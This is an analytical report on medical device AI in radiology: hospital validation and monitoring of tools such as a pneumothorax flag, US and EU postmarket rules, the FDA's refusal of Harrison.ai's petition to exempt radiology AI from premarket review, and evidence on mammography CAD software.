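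The same study shows that even a big health system collects few cases of a rare finding. The researchers used the drafts to flag unexpected pneumothoraces that needed urgent attention, without showing clinicians the alerts. Among 97,651 X-rays, 33 met the criteria, or about one in 3,000. The system flagged 24 of them, a sensitivity of 73% with a confidence interval of roughly 56% to 85%. The drafts for the nine it missed reported no significant pneumothorax, although the radiologist had called eight of these small, suspected or uncertain.

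Other studies protect patients with a second check. In *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, junior radiologists either edited AI drafts or wrote their own reports, and a senior radiologist finalised both. Reports that began as AI drafts scored higher for quality (4.36 vs 4.12). This is good evidence for using drafts in training hospitals, but it doesn't show what happens when nobody else checks the edited draft.

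The wider literature is of poor quality. Huang, Zhu and Ni (2026), in *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, reviewed 101 studies and judged none to be at low risk of bias. They could not combine results for any outcome, because no two studies measured it in a comparable way. The effect on time was mixed. In one brain MRI study, AI assistance cut reading time from 61 to 53 seconds, but using AI to draft the report's conclusion increased editing time.

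### Is a signed draft assistance or autonomy?

On IMDRF's scale, drafting software is non-autonomous because its drafts have no effect until a radiologist approves them. Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues compare this review to a senior radiologist editing a trainee's report, a practice hospitals have long accepted. The radiologist has the image open, can change any word and is responsible for the final report.

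If a draft report mentions a nodule in the right upper lobe, the radiologist can look there and confirm or delete it. If the draft omits a nodule, nothing on the screen prompts the radiologist to look, and finding it takes the same full search as it would without a draft. The software therefore assists with the findings it mentions and comes closer to autonomy with those it leaves out, especially when it drafts a completely normal report. In PRAIM, radiologists spent about half as long on mammograms that the software had tagged as normal as on those with no tag or alert.

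Time saved on dictation is harmless if the radiologist still searches the image as carefully as before. Saving 29 seconds out of 189 (15%) could plausibly come from dictation alone, but a 49% saving is harder to explain that way. Studies could show where the time is saved by timing the image search separately from the writing.

Kazemzadeh and Naderi (2026) argue in *Evidence-Linked Radiology Reporting* that developers should validate each reporting function according to its degree of automation. For drafts, this could mean testing whether radiologists still find abnormalities the software omits. If they find as many with the draft as without it, their sign-off is a real check, and a reader study plus standalone tests of the most dangerous findings may be enough. If they find fewer, some of the software's misses are reaching patients uncorrected, and the manufacturer should have to supply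 evidence closer to that required for autonomous software, including how many abnormal scans receive a normal draft report.

This test is practical. Suppose unaided radiologists find 80% of the abnormalities that the software omits, and seeing the draft lowers that to 60%. Ignoring differences between readers, a study would need only about 80 omitted abnormalities read under each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop.

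## What should a hospital check before and after it starts using a tool?

Manufacturers test their software on images they have collected, and regulators do not repeat the test at every hospital that buys it. The radiology societies of the United States, Canada, Europe, Australia and New Zealand warn in a joint statement, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024), that a tool's error rate in use may differ substantially from its error rate in testing. The causes include differences in scanners, scan protocols, patients and prevalence.

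Prevalence alone can determine whether radiologists tolerate a tool. Suppose a tool that flags pneumothorax has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Among inpatients, 5% of whom have a pneumothorax, about one flag in three is correct. Among outpatients, 0.5% of whom have one, about one flag in 23 is correct. Brady and colleagues suggest running such a tool only on inpatient X-rays.

Updates can also change a tool's behaviour. After an update to a commercial breast screening product, the recall rate changed so much that its users had to reset the threshold.

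A hospital that cannot test a tool itself should at least compare its scanners and patients with those in the manufacturer's test. If they are similar, the published accuracy is a reasonable guide to how the tool will perform at the hospital. If the test included no children, a children's hospital should use the tool only with great caution, if at all. In Europe, a hospital may have to ask the manufacturer which scanners and patients the test included.

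### What the professional bodies ask for

The fullest American guidance is the American College of Radiology's *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which the College's Council approved in May 2026. It recommends that each practice:

- set up a governance group that includes at least one physician who uses the tools
- keep an inventory of its AI, with versions, intended purposes and test results
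- test each tool on local data, against limits agreed beforehand
- train users and give them the manufacturer's instructions
- monitor performance after go-live.

The College states that its guidance does not set a legal standard of care. The guidance also excludes AI that runs only on the scanner, such as CT reconstruction. A hospital could therefore follow all of it without testing reconstruction software, which might smooth away a lesion.

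The American College of Radiology also runs a recognition programme, ARCH-AI. Under its *ARCH-AI Site Attestation Information*, a site attests that it has similar processes and registers for Assess-AI, the College's monitoring registry. The criteria do not set a minimum accuracy.

Kotter and colleagues mostly describe the European Society of Radiology's plans, such as developing monitoring strategies with manufacturers and hospitals. They also warn that triage tools may put some groups of patients ahead of others. A hospital could check for this by comparing waiting times between groups.

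The College of American Pathologists recommends that a laboratory compare diagnoses made from digital slides and from glass slides in at least 60 cases. The same pathologist reads both versions, at least two weeks apart, and the laboratory investigates if agreement is below 95%. This recommendation doesn't cover AI that reads the slides. Bani (2026), in *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes*, argues that AI needs its own evaluation because it is a clinical intervention, while digital slides mainly change where pathologists view tissue. Bani recommends testing the AI before go-live and after major changes on a small local "challenge set" that covers differences in staining, section thickness and scanner.

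These bodies differ in how far they adjust the checks to the tool's role:

| Guidance | What changes with the tool |
|---|---|
| American College of Radiology, practice parameter | Training matches the complexity of the use, and software outside FDA regulation gets extra oversight |
| American College of Radiology, ARCH-AI | A separate declaration for models that the site developed itself |
| Brady and colleagues | Frequency and type of monitoring depend on the kind of output, the risk to patients and the degree of autonomy |
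| Kotter and colleagues | Triage tools need clearer rules, but there is no scale of checks |
| College of American Pathologists | A new validation for each new use of digital slides, whatever AI the laboratory runs on them |

Only the joint statement by Brady and colleagues comes close to matching monitoring to a tool's role. They consider periodic re-evaluation adequate for measurement and workflow tools, or where a failure would not harm patients immediately. They want robust continuous monitoring in place before any hospital uses autonomous software, and a quick way to switch the software off. The minimum for other tools is less clear, because they ask in one place for a yearly re-evaluation of every tool and in another for a yearly decision on whether re-evaluation is necessary.

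The lighter requirements for assistive tools rely on radiologists noticing errors before they finalise a report. Brady and colleagues cite a mammography experiment in which even the most experienced readers did significantly worse when a supposed AI suggested the wrong category. A marking or scoring tool may therefore need closer monitoring than their statement implies.

### From proposal to routine use

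Suppose a hospital wants to buy the pneumothorax flag. Under the College's guidance, a clinician who supports the purchase presents the case to the governance group, but neither that clinician nor the vendor sits on the group. The group first compares the tool's intended use with how the clinic plans to use it. Emergency doctors who plan to send patients home when no flag appears would be using the tool off-label, which the College accepts only if the practice has made an informed decision about it. Brady and colleagues suggest asking how often each likely error will occur, whether anyone will notice it, whether they will correct it, and what harm will follow if they don't.

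The hospital then runs the tool silently, without showing clinicians its output. *Does It Work, Help, and Stay?* (2025) proposes starting offline with stored cases, before a limited trial and then full deployment. Stored cases are quick to collect and can include plenty of pneumothoraces, but live cases reveal practical faults, such as images the software rejects or results that arrive after the radiologist has finished. *From scanner to scalpel* (Saini, Jassar and colleagues, 2026) recommends measuring processing failures and delays during silent running for a tool that outlines brain tumours.

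Radiologists' reports usually serve as the reference standard. If a second radiologist reviews only the cases where the tool and the report disagree, the tool's score can only go up, because the second radiologist never sees the errors that the tool and the report share. The second radiologist should also review some of the cases where the tool and the report agree, without knowing which cases are in which group.

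The group should write down its acceptance limits before it sees the results. For a flag, these might cover the share of scans flagged, the number of missed pneumothoraces and the delay. Brady and colleagues prefer predictive values to the AUC because false alarms shape radiologists' experience of a tool. They also recommend counting how many findings the radiologist and the tool detect between them. If the results fall outside the limits, the hospital may be able to change the operating point, but only where the manufacturer and the law allow it, as *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI* notes.

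Training can use mistakes from the silent run to show users the tool's typical false alarms and misses. The College encourages further training once a tool has been in use for some time, and new staff will need training too. Referring doctors may also need a briefing, because many hospitals send AI results to the image archive, where these doctors can see them.

A few users should start using the tool before everyone else, and everyone should know who can switch it off and what happens then. Saini and colleagues recommend setting rules in advance for stopping a tool or returning to an earlier version. The hospital can keep the test cases and rerun them after each update.

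In later audits, a hospital can find misses by searching radiologists' reports for pneumothorax and checking which of those scans the tool flagged. This is much quicker than random sampling, because with the example tool, 100 unflagged X-rays would contain on average only 0.6 missed pneumothoraces. A small random sample is still worthwhile because it may reveal cases that both the tool and the radiologist missed.

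### What 200 local cases can show

Suppose the silent run covers 200 consecutive X-rays, ten of them with a pneumothorax, and the tool performs as advertised.

| What the hospital checks | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 9 of 10 found | 60% to 98% |
| Specificity | 171 of 190 left unflagged | 85% to 94% |
| Share of flags that are right | 9 of 28 | 18% to 51% |
| Processing failures | 0 of 200 | Below 1.5% |

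The hospital has learned a fair amount about false alarms and technical reliability but very little about missed disease. If it had required the tool to find at least eight of the ten cases, a tool with a true sensitivity of 70% would pass 38% of the time. Requiring nine would cut that to 15%, but a tool with 90% sensitivity would then fail about a quarter of the time.

The test can still catch a major fault. A tool with 90% sensitivity would find five or fewer of the ten only about once in 600 tests, so a result that bad almost certainly means something is wrong with the tool, the connection or the images.

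Ten positive cases are also too few for choosing a threshold. If the hospital lowers the threshold until the tool just catches all ten, the tool's sensitivity on the test is 100%, but on average it will catch only ten of every eleven future positive cases, or about 91%.

If the hospital added 50 known pneumothoraces from the archive and the tool found 54 of the 60, the interval would narrow to between 80% and 95%. The hospital should still calculate the share of correct flags from the consecutive cases alone.

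The remaining uncertainty may be tolerable for a tool that only flags scans for triage, but for software that clears scans without human review, the hospital has to rely on the manufacturer's evidence about missed disease.

### Watching the flag rate

The UK's Royal College of Radiologists, in *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices*, compares monitoring to the MOT, the annual roadworthiness test for British cars. The easiest regular check is the share of scans that the tool flags each day, because staff don't need to know the right answers to measure it. They plot the daily figure on a control chart with upper and lower limits, often three standard deviations from the average, and investigate any day outside them.

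If the hospital takes 200 chest X-rays a day and 5% of them show a pneumothorax, the tool flags 28 a day on average, with a standard deviation of about five. Staff would investigate any day with 13 or fewer flags, or 43 or more.

| What changes | Average flags per day | Typical time until the chart signals |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 28 | About ten months (a false alarm) |
| New scanner software doubles false alarms, from 10% to 20% | 47 | One or two days |
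| Sensitivity falls from 90% to 60% | 25 | About seven months |

A fall in sensitivity affects only the ten X-rays that show a pneumothorax, while a change in the scanner or its software can affect all 200. Losing three flags a day is well within normal variation, but a cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which adds up small daily deviations, would detect the loss in about a month. Three fewer flags might also mean that fewer patients had a pneumothorax, or that the tool raised slightly fewer false alarms.

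In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) tried CUSUM charts on the results of two commercial AI products run on stored chest X-rays. Several of the researchers work for Newton's Tree, the company behind the monitoring platform. The rates of positive results were mostly stable. The charts were tuned to detect a doubling or halving of the odds of a positive result, which suits finding scanner faults better than finding missed disease. At the example hospital, those odds would fall by only about a third even if the tool missed every pneumothorax.

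The study covered two NHS trusts but reported these rates for only one, because the platform kept raw data for 30 days and the researchers extracted the other trust's data too late. A hospital should decide how long it will keep monitoring data before the tool goes live.

Luis and colleagues also recorded how often readers accepted the AI's results over ten sessions in three months. Acceptance was stable at one trust and rose at the other. They interpret the rise as a possible sign of growing automation bias. The study had no reference standard, so it cannot show whether the readers were wrong to agree more often.

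Comparing the tool's flags with radiologists' reports reveals missed disease much sooner. The example hospital's radiologists would report about 70 pneumothoraces a week, and after the fall in sensitivity the tool would flag about 42 of them instead of 63. Assess-AI works similarly. According to the American College of Radiology, sites submit AI results and de-identified reports, a language model extracts the findings from the reports, and each site can investigate the disagreements.

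This method suits triage tools best, because a radiologist reads every scan. It cannot detect disease that the radiologist also missed, and agreement will look too high if the radiologist relied on the tool's marks. Many measurements can't be checked this way because the report contains no equivalent. When software clears scans alone, there is no radiologist's report to compare with its output, so systems such as Vara's ATMON have to track rates instead.

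### Small hospitals

This work needs staff and money. The American College of Radiology told the FDA in February 2026 that US radiology providers receive no dedicated payment for validating or monitoring AI, and that most practices, especially small ones, will have to rely on manufacturers' assurances. According to *On Hallucinations in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content for Nuclear Medicine Imaging*, US regulation does not require continuous monitoring in radiology practice. Brady and colleagues cite a European survey in which a large majority of respondents did not regularly check their tools' accuracy.

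Accreditation is one proposed way to give patients and insurers an independent check on a hospital's procedures. The American College of Radiology (ACR) launched an accreditation programme for facilities that use AI on 1 December 2026, and ten pilot sites will start in early 2027, according to Imaging Technology News' *ACR Creates Radiology Facility AI Accreditation Program* (2026). The programme will assess governance, local acceptance testing, training and monitoring, and it will cover some AI that the FDA does not regulate as a device. It would not fund this work or supply more positive cases.

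Small hospitals may also be slow to join ARCH-AI. Radiology Business' *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI* reports that the program had 22 health systems with 965 facilities, an average of about 44 each, so the early members were mostly large groups.

Shared registries address the shortage of cases more directly. Kotter and colleagues also favour collecting performance data from larger populations to reduce the burden on users. If 30 hospitals each contribute ten pneumothoraces, the pooled sensitivity is accurate to within three or four percentage points. But the pooled sensitivity could be 90% even if the tool finds only 60% of pneumothoraces at one hospital. A small hospital would learn more from the results of sites with the same scanner and software version, if the registry reported them separately.

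Assess-AI also covers a limited range of uses. The College names 12, including brain haemorrhage, pneumothorax, bone age and breast density, but none is cancer detection. For the tools the registry covers, a small hospital could estimate sensitivity mainly from the registry's data and use its own 200 cases to check false alarms, rejected images and whether results reach the right place in time.

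## Can monitoring after release replace review before it?

Manufacturers keep legal duties after a product goes on sale. In October 2025 the Australian company Harrison.ai asked the FDA to let stronger postmarket duties replace premarket review for some radiology software, and in April 2026 the FDA refused. They disagreed largely about how much anyone can learn from software already in use on patients.

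### What the law requires after sale

| Duty | United States, most class II software | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints | Record and investigate them | Record and investigate them |
| Serious harm | Report within 30 days of learning of it | Report within 15 days, or 10 after a death |
| Recalls and corrections | Report those made to reduce a health risk, within 10 working days | Report them before carrying them out, except in emergencies |
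| Collecting performance data | Only if the FDA orders it or a special control requires it | A surveillance plan for every device, with clinical follow-up unless the manufacturer can justify leaving it out |
| Regular reports | None | At least every two years for class IIa, and every year for IIb and III |

The European rules require a company to actively look for problems. For instance, the maker of a pneumothorax flag might compare a year of flags from five hospitals with the final radiology reports. From August 2028 the AI Act will also require a monitoring plan, which the company can combine with the one it already has.

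After a device is released, US law relies mostly on reports of problems. The FDA can order a surveillance study if a device's failure would probably have serious health consequences, but it does so only occasionally. It could also require monitoring through the special controls for a type of device, which can include post-market surveillance (FDA, 2025).

### Why a miss seldom becomes a report

Suppose a triage tool fails to flag a pneumothorax, and a radiologist finds the collapsed lung on opening the X-ray forty minutes later. The radiologist phones the ward and writes the report, but nothing prompts anyone to tell the FDA that the tool missed it. The American College of Radiology told the agency that disagreements between the AI and the radiologist rarely seem serious enough to interrupt work and file a report with MAUDE, the FDA's database of device problems.

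When a marking tool and the radiologist both miss a cancer, the software's part in the error is hard to trace. The cancer may surface a year or two later, and someone would then have to go back to the old mammogram, find out what the software had marked, and decide that the missing mark contributed to the error. According to Aguilar (2026), in *FDA rejects proposal to deregulate AI devices*, the FDA noted that false positives can also put patients at risk but do not get documented as adverse events.

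Even diligent reporting would not solve the problem, because a tool that works as advertised still misses some cases. If a tool with 90% sensitivity reads a million X-rays a year and 1% show a pneumothorax, it will miss 1,000 cases. If its sensitivity fell to 80%, it would miss 2,000, but no individual miss would look different from the expected ones. Detecting the decline would require the miss rate, which a database of complaints cannot provide.

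In January 2021 the US Department of Health and Human Services proposed to exempt 84 device types from 510(k) review, including software that marks lung nodules on CT, as AuntMinnie's *Biden administration nixes FDA plan to lift reviews of AI software* reported. The department relied entirely on counts of reports in MAUDE, FDA's database of adverse events, and for 50 of the device types it counted only reports of deaths. Three months later, under a new administration, it withdrew the plan. The withdrawal notice, FDA's *Making Permanent Regulatory Flexibilities Provided During the COVID–19 Public Health Emergency* (2021), explains that a low count may mean only that few devices are in use, and that wrong readings can lead to wrong clinical decisions without appearing in the database.

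### Changes a company can plan in advance

The predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lets a manufacturer update cleared software without a new submission. It has three parts:

1. a description of the changes the company intends to make
2. a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing each change
3. an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes.

Suppose the pneumothorax flag does worse on portable X-rays, and its maker wants permission to retrain it on more of them twice a year. The protocol could require testing each new version and the cleared version on the same cases. The company would release the update only if it could rule out a loss of more than five percentage points in sensitivity. If the versions are equally good but disagree on 6% of pneumothoraces, about 190 positive cases would give the update an 80% chance of passing. Testing the versions on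 separate cases would take roughly 565 positive cases per version for the same chance.

Comparing each update with the cleared version rather than the previous update also stops small losses in performance from adding up. US law has a similar safeguard when a competitor names the device as its predicate. The FDA compares the competitor's product with the version it cleared, not with one the company later changed under its plan.

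The FDA expects changes made under the plan to stay within the device's intended use and, generally, its indications. The company could not use its plan to add detection of pleural effusion, draw boxes on the image or start reading CT scans. It also has to specify the changes and the tests beforehand, so a plan to "improve the algorithm" would be too vague. Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026) advises companies to set these limits before they finish testing the original product.

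### What Harrison.ai asked for

The consultancy Rubrum Advising filed the petition for Harrison.ai. The petition covered marking tools (CADe), scoring tools (CADx), tools that do both (CADe/x) and triage tools (CADt). Together these make up about 15% of the clearances on the FDA's AI list, according to Harrison.ai's announcement, *Harrison.ai Submits FDA Petition to Increase US Access to Innovative Radiology AI*.

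Under the petition's proposal, a company with one cleared triage tool could launch others without a 510(k). A company with one cleared marking or scoring tool could do the same with any product of those kinds, because the petition described the special controls for CADe, CADx and CADe/x as "largely aligned", Carey reported in *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*. A company whose only cleared product marked tooth decay on dental X-rays could therefore have sold software that scores breast lesions for cancer.

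In return, the manufacturer would have to:

- monitor the product's performance under a post-market plan
- let sites export the AI's results
- put the instructions for use inside the software
- sell only to sites with a training programme, whose main users can interpret the images without the software.

The existing special controls would still have applied, so a marking tool would have had to improve readers' performance. But the company would have chosen how to prove it, and the FDA would not have checked the proof before sale. The American College of Radiology pointed out that the regulations do not explicitly require multi-reader studies, although the FDA commonly recommends them. According to Radiology Business' *Radiology artificial intelligence firm asks FDA to exempt certain devices*, the petition suggested that companies might instead study many findings at once.

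If the FDA does not answer such a petition within 180 days, the law treats the petition as granted. The agency replied with less than three weeks left.

### The argument from access

Harrison.ai begins its case with a shortage of radiologists. In *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, its response to the refusal, the company cites a forecast that the United States will be short of up to 42,000 by 2033, and estimates that AI helps with only about 1% of the country's diagnostic radiology tasks. An X-ray taken at night in a rural hospital may wait a long time to be read, and software that checks for more than 100 findings might catch a tumour nobody was looking for.

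Two Massachusetts General Hospital doctors supported Harrison.ai in RealClearHealth's *The FDA's AI Double-Talk* (2026), disclosing that they know the company through board service and joint research. They wrote that its chest X-ray software can identify 124 findings abroad but is authorised for only five in the United States. They also cited a review in which 97% of ophthalmology AI devices were on sale in the EU and 8% in the US.

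These numbers show that American patients have access to fewer tools, but not that they are worse off. Some of the gap reflects lighter checking in Europe, where a class IIb product can be certified without a notified body examining that particular product before sale. The shortage argument is also incomplete, because the petition covered only software that assists a radiologist who still reads the scan. Such software eases a shortage only if it makes reading faster or gets urgent scans read sooner.

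Regulation is also not the only possible reason for the 1% figure. The FDA cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices through the 510(k) route in 2025, so hospitals have many to choose from. Cost probably matters too. The American College of Radiology warned that an exemption might even make payment harder to obtain, because the criteria for a permanent US billing code rely on clear regulatory status and published evidence.

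Still, Harrison.ai has a point about how the present system divides products. A radiologist looks at the whole chest, but a company that must prove a benefit for each finding has good reason to submit a product that covers only four or five. The software company Quibim told the FDA that this leaves American clinicians with tools for isolated tasks.

### What the commenters said

The FDA received more than 45 comments, and most opposed the petition. The American College of Radiology neither supported nor opposed it, but made ten recommendations in case the FDA granted a modified version. Most of them would have narrowed the petition considerably. Under these recommendations, an earlier clearance would have counted only for the same type of device in a related clinical area. Experience with a marking tool for chest X-rays would not have counted for chest CT, and clearance of a narrow model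 would not have covered a foundation model with a broader task.

The College also wanted random audits, compulsory participation in an independent national registry, and public summaries to replace the 510(k) summaries that would disappear. It had an interest in the registry requirement because it runs a registry, Assess-AI. Since Assess-AI doesn't cover cancer detection, a cancer-scoring tool would have had no suitable registry.

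The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2026) opposed the exemption outright, arguing that failures in radiology AI can go unnoticed, that a model validated in one setting may perform worse in another, and that monitoring systems are too undeveloped to replace review before release. But it agreed that rules written for devices that don't change are a poor fit for AI, because software that must stay "locked" cannot adapt to new scanners or patients. Instead of the exemption, it proposed making change control plans compulsory and letting hospitals as well as vendors report performance problems directly to the FDA.

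The most direct objection to replacing review with monitoring came from a think tank, the National Center for Health Research. Its *NCHR Written Comment on Exempting AI and Computer-Assisted Medical Devices* (2026) argued that routine testing might uncover a dangerous tool only after it had harmed too many patients. It cited older mammography marking software, which spread widely before studies found more false alarms and no clear reduction in deaths. That example supports monitoring more than the Center acknowledged, because the software had gone through premarket approval, a stricter process than the 510(k) review the Center was defending.

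Vendors disagreed about the petition. Radiology Business reported that Lunit, which sells chest X-ray and mammography AI, supported it, arguing that repeating the 510(k) for each minor update or new type of lesion adds little safety. RevealDx, another vendor, asked the FDA to reject the petition entirely. A change control plan already covers many minor updates, so the disagreement is about new types of lesion.

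### The refusal, argument by argument

To exempt a class II device, the FDA must find that a 510(k) is not needed to assure its safety and effectiveness. It normally considers the device's history of false claims and risks, whether the characteristics that make it work are well established, whether users would notice harmful changes in time, and whether changes might alter the device's class. In a letter dated 1 April 2026, the agency concluded that the petition had not justified an exemption.

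**One clearance does not prove a company's competence.** The petition, as quoted in Mintz's *FDA in Flux* (2026), argued that a clearance reflects "proficiency in processes" that a company will apply to its next product. The FDA replied that a clearance shows only that one device is substantially equivalent to another. The company may not follow the same processes next time, and they may not suit the next task.

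The FDA is right not to rely on a single clearance, which a company could obtain for the easiest product it can think of. Ten clearances and a clean inspection record would surely count for something, but the petition required only one clearance, and the FDA found no evidence in the petition that earlier success predicts later success. Mintz notes that the same reasoning could apply to any class II device.

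**Detection and diagnosis tools need different tests.** The FDA objected to treating detection (CADe), diagnosis (CADx) and combined (CADe/x) tools as interchangeable. A detection tool needs to be tested on whether it marks the right location and how many false marks it makes per image, while a diagnostic tool needs to be tested on lesions with a known diagnosis, usually from biopsy. The FDA also said that even a new indication for the same type of tool can require different clinical expertise, data collection and reference standards.

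Harrison.ai was correct that the regulations use similar wording for all three types, but "improves reader performance" doesn't specify which readers, cases or reference standard a company should use. That is enough reason to reject the exemption as drafted, but not the College's narrower version, which would let a company with a cleared CT marking tool for the chest launch one for the abdomen.

The FDA said it had put every submission under one product code on hold, each time partly because of the testing. Carey reported that many of the companies already had a CAD authorisation. Harrison.ai, which describes the testing problems as present in "most cases", draws the opposite conclusion from the same statistic, arguing that if every applicant fails at first, the expectations themselves need a closer look.

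The hold statistic cannot settle this, because a hold only pauses the review while the company answers questions. Suppose the FDA held 20 submissions. If 18 companies sent in a reanalysis and sold the same product with the same claims, the holds mainly caused delays. If eight companies instead had to drop a finding, change the threshold or correct an inflated sensitivity, the review protected patients. Neither side reported how often these outcomes occurred. Harrison.ai suggests that the FDA track how often companies remove findings or narrow their claims during review, which would help answer the question whichever side the results favoured.

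However, the statistic weakens the petition's main premise. If prior clearance had taught companies how to test CAD products to the FDA's satisfaction, at least some of the experienced companies should have avoided a hold.

**Radiologists often can't see the errors.** The FDA responded to the claim that radiologists would notice unsafe changes by saying that the truth about a patient often emerges too late. This argument holds better for some tools than others. A radiologist who opens a flagged X-ray and sees a normal lung knows at once that the flag was wrong. The radiologist will also discover a missed flag on reaching the scan, but by then the delay has happened, and the FDA's criterion requires users to notice a problem before it causes harm. It may be impossible to tell whether a cancer score is right without a biopsy. The FDA's argument is therefore strongest for CADx and CADe/x and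 weakest for triage tools that flag something obvious.

The petition pointed to the small number of adverse events linked to these devices. The FDA replied, as it had in 2021, that the adverse event database misses performance failures, and added that its own reviews may have kept the number down. It also objected that each manufacturer would assess its own risks and decide what monitoring was enough, while the agency could not evaluate individual plans. Al-Faruque (2026), in *This Week at FDA*, reported that the agency considered the exemption both legally barred and contrary to the public interest.

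The American College of Radiology had proposed a partial remedy, in which companies would have deposited their validation evidence in a confidential FDA file. The agency could have consulted the evidence without an inspection, even before the product went on sale, but the company would not have had to wait for a review.

The FDA recommended change control plans as a way to achieve some of the petition's aims. Harrison.ai replied that these plans do not solve its problem, which is correct for new findings. Under both the petition's proposal and a change control plan, a company tests a new version itself and releases it without waiting for the FDA, but with a change control plan the FDA has already read the test protocol and agreed to the pass mark.

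### Which questions can monitoring answer?

| Question before sale | Can monitoring answer it? | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Does the software run properly on different scanners? | Yes, from rejected images and unusual flag rates | Days |
| How many false alarms does it raise in ordinary patients? | Yes for findings visible on the image, but suspected cancers need further tests | Weeks to months |
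| How often does a triage tool miss its target? | Yes, if sites pool their results and compare them with radiologists' reports | Weeks |
| How often does a marking tool miss cancer? | Partly, by following patients up | A year or more |
| Do readers do better with the software? | Only with a comparison group | Months to years |

Monitoring is clearly better than review for some questions. Studies done before launch cannot show what happens when a hospital later buys a new scanner, or, if they use an enriched set of stored cases, how many false alarms radiologists will tolerate in routine practice.

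Monitoring after release is a poor way to find out whether software helps or harms radiologists' performance. Suppose a marking tool makes radiologists slightly less careful, and cancer detection in a screening programme falls from 6.0 to 5.5 per 1,000 women. The programme would need to compare about 360,000 women screened before launch with the same number screened afterwards to have an 80% chance of detecting that fall. By then radiologists would have missed about 180 additional cancers, and a change in the women attending or the radiologists on duty could still explain the difference. A reader study on stored images can test for the same effect without putting patients at risk, because they have already had their diagnosis.

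Monitoring works best for triage tools, but the petition would save companies less time and money on these, because a triage tool needs only a standalone test and the FDA cleared one of Harrison.ai's own in 95 days. Companies would save the most by skipping review of marking and scoring tools, where they might avoid a large reader study and where monitoring is a poor replacement for review.

A more promising alternative, one of several that Harrison.ai now supports, is to count routine data from other countries as evidence before an American launch. If software has run on a million chest X-rays in Britain and Australia, a finding that occurs once in 2,000 examinations will have appeared about 500 times. Those cases are more than enough to estimate sensitivity to within five percentage points, which a company could otherwise do only by searching archives for rare cases.

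Because radiologists abroad saw the software's output before they wrote their reports, experts would have to reread a sample of the scans without seeing that output. The company would also need enough scans from machines and patients like those in American hospitals. Even then, the results would show the software's accuracy but not its effect on readers, so a marking tool would still need a reader study, though perhaps a smaller one.

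## Do the requirements predict how tools perform in practice?

The mammography marking software that the National Center for Health Research cited against Harrison.ai's petition is a good test case for this question because researchers have compared hundreds of thousands of mammograms read with and without it.

### The case for marking mammograms

The FDA approved the first of these products, R2 Technology's ImageChecker, in June 1998. An FDA reviewer told the advisory panel that the software could mark 31% to 44% more potentially positive mammograms for further review, according to The Gray Sheet's *R2's ImageChecker CAD Unanimously Endorsed By Radiology Panel*.

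Second Look, a competitor, followed in January 2002. FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2002) describes the evidence behind it. The main study worked backwards from women with a cancer diagnosis:

1. The company collected 377 of their earlier mammograms, which radiologists had read as normal or benign up to two years before the mammogram that led to the diagnosis.
2. Three radiologists reread these images without knowing the outcome. In 177 cases, at least one of them wanted to investigate the place where the cancer later appeared.
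3. The software processed those 177 mammograms and marked the cancer in 62.7% of them.
4. The company estimated how many of these marks a radiologist would have acted on. If two of the three panel members had picked out the cancer unaided, a mark on it counted as two-thirds of a detection. The total came to 80.3.
5. It divided 80.3 by the 306 missed cancers that might have been visible, and concluded that the software would cut missed cancers by at least 26.2%.

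No radiologist used the software at any point in this calculation.

A second study examined false alarms. Ten experienced radiologists read 3,946 screening mammograms, first alone and then with the software's marks. The marks led them to recall 20 more women, which raised the recall rate from 16.6% to 17.2%. The women screened would have had fewer than 20 detectable cancers among them, too few to show whether radiologists found more cancers with the software.

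The instructions told radiologists to finish their own reading before looking at the software's marks. If they did, the software could add detections but not remove any, and the FDA accepted that the software did not increase the risk of missing a lesion when used as labelled.

In 2001, radiologists used computer-aided detection software on fewer than 5% of American screening mammograms. Medicare raised its payment for the software in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists used it on 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms, according to Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015) in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*. They put the cost at more than $400 million a year.

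### What happened in routine use

In 2007 a team led by Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, reported that the software had not improved accuracy at the sites using it, as AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity* noted. The data covered 429,345 mammograms from 43 facilities in three states between 1998 and 2002. Seven of the facilities installed ImageChecker during that time, with these results:

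| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% (not a significant change) |
| Biopsies per 1,000 mammograms | 14.7 | 17.6 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 |

Only 156 women in the "after" group had cancer, so the sensitivity figure is imprecise. Across all 43 facilities, the AUC was 0.871 with the software and 0.919 without it, after adjustment for differences among patients and among radiologists.

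The AuntMinnie article, however, was mainly about a study by Gromet, who found that the software raised a single reader's sensitivity with only a small increase in recalls. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) describes a randomised trial of 31,057 women, but it tested whether one reader with the software could match two readers without it, so it cannot show whether one reader does better with the software than alone.

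Lehman and colleagues addressed two possible objections to the study by Fenton's team, that it used film mammograms and that its radiologists were new to the software. They analysed 625,625 digital mammograms read by 271 radiologists between 2003 and 2009. The radiologists used the software for about four-fifths of the mammograms. Sensitivity was 85.3% with the software and 87.3% without it, and specificity was 91.6% with it and 91.4% without it. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 examinations either way. With the software they found slightly more cancers confined to the milk ducts, some of which never become dangerous, but no more invasive ones. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with the software did not change the results.

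Among the 107 radiologists who read both with and without the software, sensitivity was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without it. Lehman and colleagues advise caution because this result comes from a subgroup. Radiologists may also have used the software on harder cases. Still, the result is the opposite of what the instructions for use implied, since marks that a radiologist sees only after a complete reading should not cause missed cancers.

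### Why the early studies did not foresee this

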